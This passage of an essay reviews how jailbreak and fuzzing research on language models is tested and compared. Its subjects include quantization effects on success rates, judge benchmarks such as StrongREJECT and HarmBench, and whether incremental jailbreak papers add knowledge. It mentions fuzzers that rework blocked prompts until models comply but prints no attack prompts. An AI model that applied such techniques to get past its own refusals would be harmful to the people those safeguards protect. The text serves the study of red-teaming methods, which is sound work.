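Results can also vary between downloaded copies of the same model. To run a model on cheaper hardware, people often store its internal numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. Across several quantized copies of a small Llama 2 model from one supplier, the success rate ranged from 6.64% to 29.59%. Copies from another supplier gave different results. A paper that names only "Llama 2 7B" therefore doesn't give enough information to repeat its experiment exactly.

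Papers on fuzzing had the lowest average rate of problems in the study, at 15.28%, but they used language models to find bugs in ordinary software, so that figure doesn't cover jailbreak papers. Jailbreak papers belong with research on the security and safety of the models themselves, where the two groups averaged about 20%. The study shows that security venues published many papers with avoidable weaknesses, but it included no machine-learning conferences, so it can't show whether NeurIPS or ICML did better.

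The reviewers' average agreement was 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is reasonable for such judgements, but low enough that small differences between groups of papers deserve little weight.

### Shared judges and benchmarks

Other researchers have tried to make jailbreak results easier to compare. *JailbreakEval* (Ran and colleagues, 2024) reviews how papers decide whether an attack succeeded and provides a toolkit for running different judges on the same answers. Researchers can use it to check whether their attack still beats its rivals under a different judge. If the ranking changes, the claimed improvement may come from the judge.

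Souly and colleagues' StrongREJECT benchmark (2024) scores how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused. They found that earlier judges often rated jailbreaks as more successful than human readers did, and that some jailbreaks made the model's answers less capable. Both findings support the worry that a fuzzer may drift towards compliant but useless answers.

The two best-known shared benchmarks for attacks, HarmBench (ICML 2024) and JailbreakBench (NeurIPS 2024), also came from machine-learning venues. Both provide a common set of harmful requests and a standard way to score answers, and both compare attacks with defences. JailbreakBench also collects the jailbreak prompts, so others can check a result without searching for the prompts again.

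Security conferences can check more of an individual paper's files, but these benchmarks help make results comparable across papers, which no badge can do. Two fuzzers can both have working code, yet their results can't be compared if they were tested with different questions, budgets and judges. Researchers may still tune their attacks to a shared benchmark's judge, so it remains useful to test on fresh questions and read a sample of answers.

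### Whether another attack adds knowledge

*Do Not Write That Jailbreak Paper*, a 2025 essay in the ICLR Blogposts track, argues that even a well-tested attack can teach researchers very little. It says too many papers take a known weakness and raise the success rate by a few points. It compares jailbreak research to researchers' long competition to improve recognition scores on ImageNet, a collection of images.

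The essay recommends that researchers consider whether they will find a new vulnerability or only exploit an old one more efficiently. A paper would pass this test if it broke a defence with a serious claim to robustness or studied a new kind of product, but not if it only offered another fictional scenario or encoding for the same trick. According to the essay, there is also little value in showing that a small change to a blocked prompt makes it work again, because researchers already know that blocking individual prompts leaves the underlying weakness in place.

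The last point describes *LLM-Fuzzer*'s GPT-3.5 example in the preprint rather closely, since a modified version of the blocked prompt worked again. In 2023 it was still useful to show that a program could do this at scale. A later fuzzer that shows the same thing with a slightly higher success rate would have a weaker claim to novelty.

Yu and colleagues had already given a practical reply when they argued for automation on the grounds that developers need a search they can rerun whenever a model changes. *FuzzLLM* makes a similar case for testing models before release. Software companies likewise rerun their tests on each new version, even if the previous one passed.

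This is a good argument for maintaining a fuzzer and using it often, but a weaker one for publishing another, since a developer can rerun an existing program without a new conference paper. A new fuzzer would help developers if it found failures that existing programs miss, or found the same ones with fewer queries. A comparison with equal budgets and strong baselines would show whether it does, but *LLM-Fuzzer*'s comparison with its rivals is weakest in those two respects.

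The essay also includes objections from colleagues, some of whom argue that incremental papers bring people into the field and build skills that may lead to larger discoveries. The essay largely accepts this but favors more promising problems for newcomers. Others point out that researchers are bad at predicting the importance of their own work. That is a reason for reviewers to share the decision, though reviewers can misjudge importance too.

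Small gains are also hard to measure. Suppose two equally good fuzzers each run once on Llama 2, and their scores vary as much as *LLM-Fuzzer*'s best-prompt score, which has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The first would beat the second by five points or more about 12% of the time by chance. A team that tries several versions and reports the best is even more likely to find such a lead. An incremental paper therefore needs more careful testing than one reporting a very large effect, even though its result matters less.

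### Why venue differences don't identify a cause

Even if papers at security venues were better tested on average, the venues' rules might not be the reason. Researchers trained in software security may repeat experiments out of habit, wherever they submit. Reviewers may also select papers that were already rigorous without improving any of them. In either case, adopting the same rules at another conference would do little to improve how attacks are tested.

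Later papers had access to better judges and more baselines than the sampled papers from 2024. Comparing older machine-learning papers with newer security papers could therefore make general progress in the field look like the effect of a rule.

A better study would compare preprints with their published versions at both kinds of venue. Reviewers who didn't know where a paper had appeared could score each version on the six criteria. If security papers improved more between the two versions, that would be some evidence their review process helped. The researchers would still need to account for the extra time, since authors have more chances to improve a paper that spends a year under review than one that gets a decision in four months.

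Researchers could also compare jailbreak papers from before and after USENIX's move to artifacts at submission, using ICML or NeurIPS papers from the same years to account for progress in the field. They would need many more papers than this sample contains. They should also include rejected papers where possible, because a stricter rule could raise the average quality of published work just by keeping weaker papers out.
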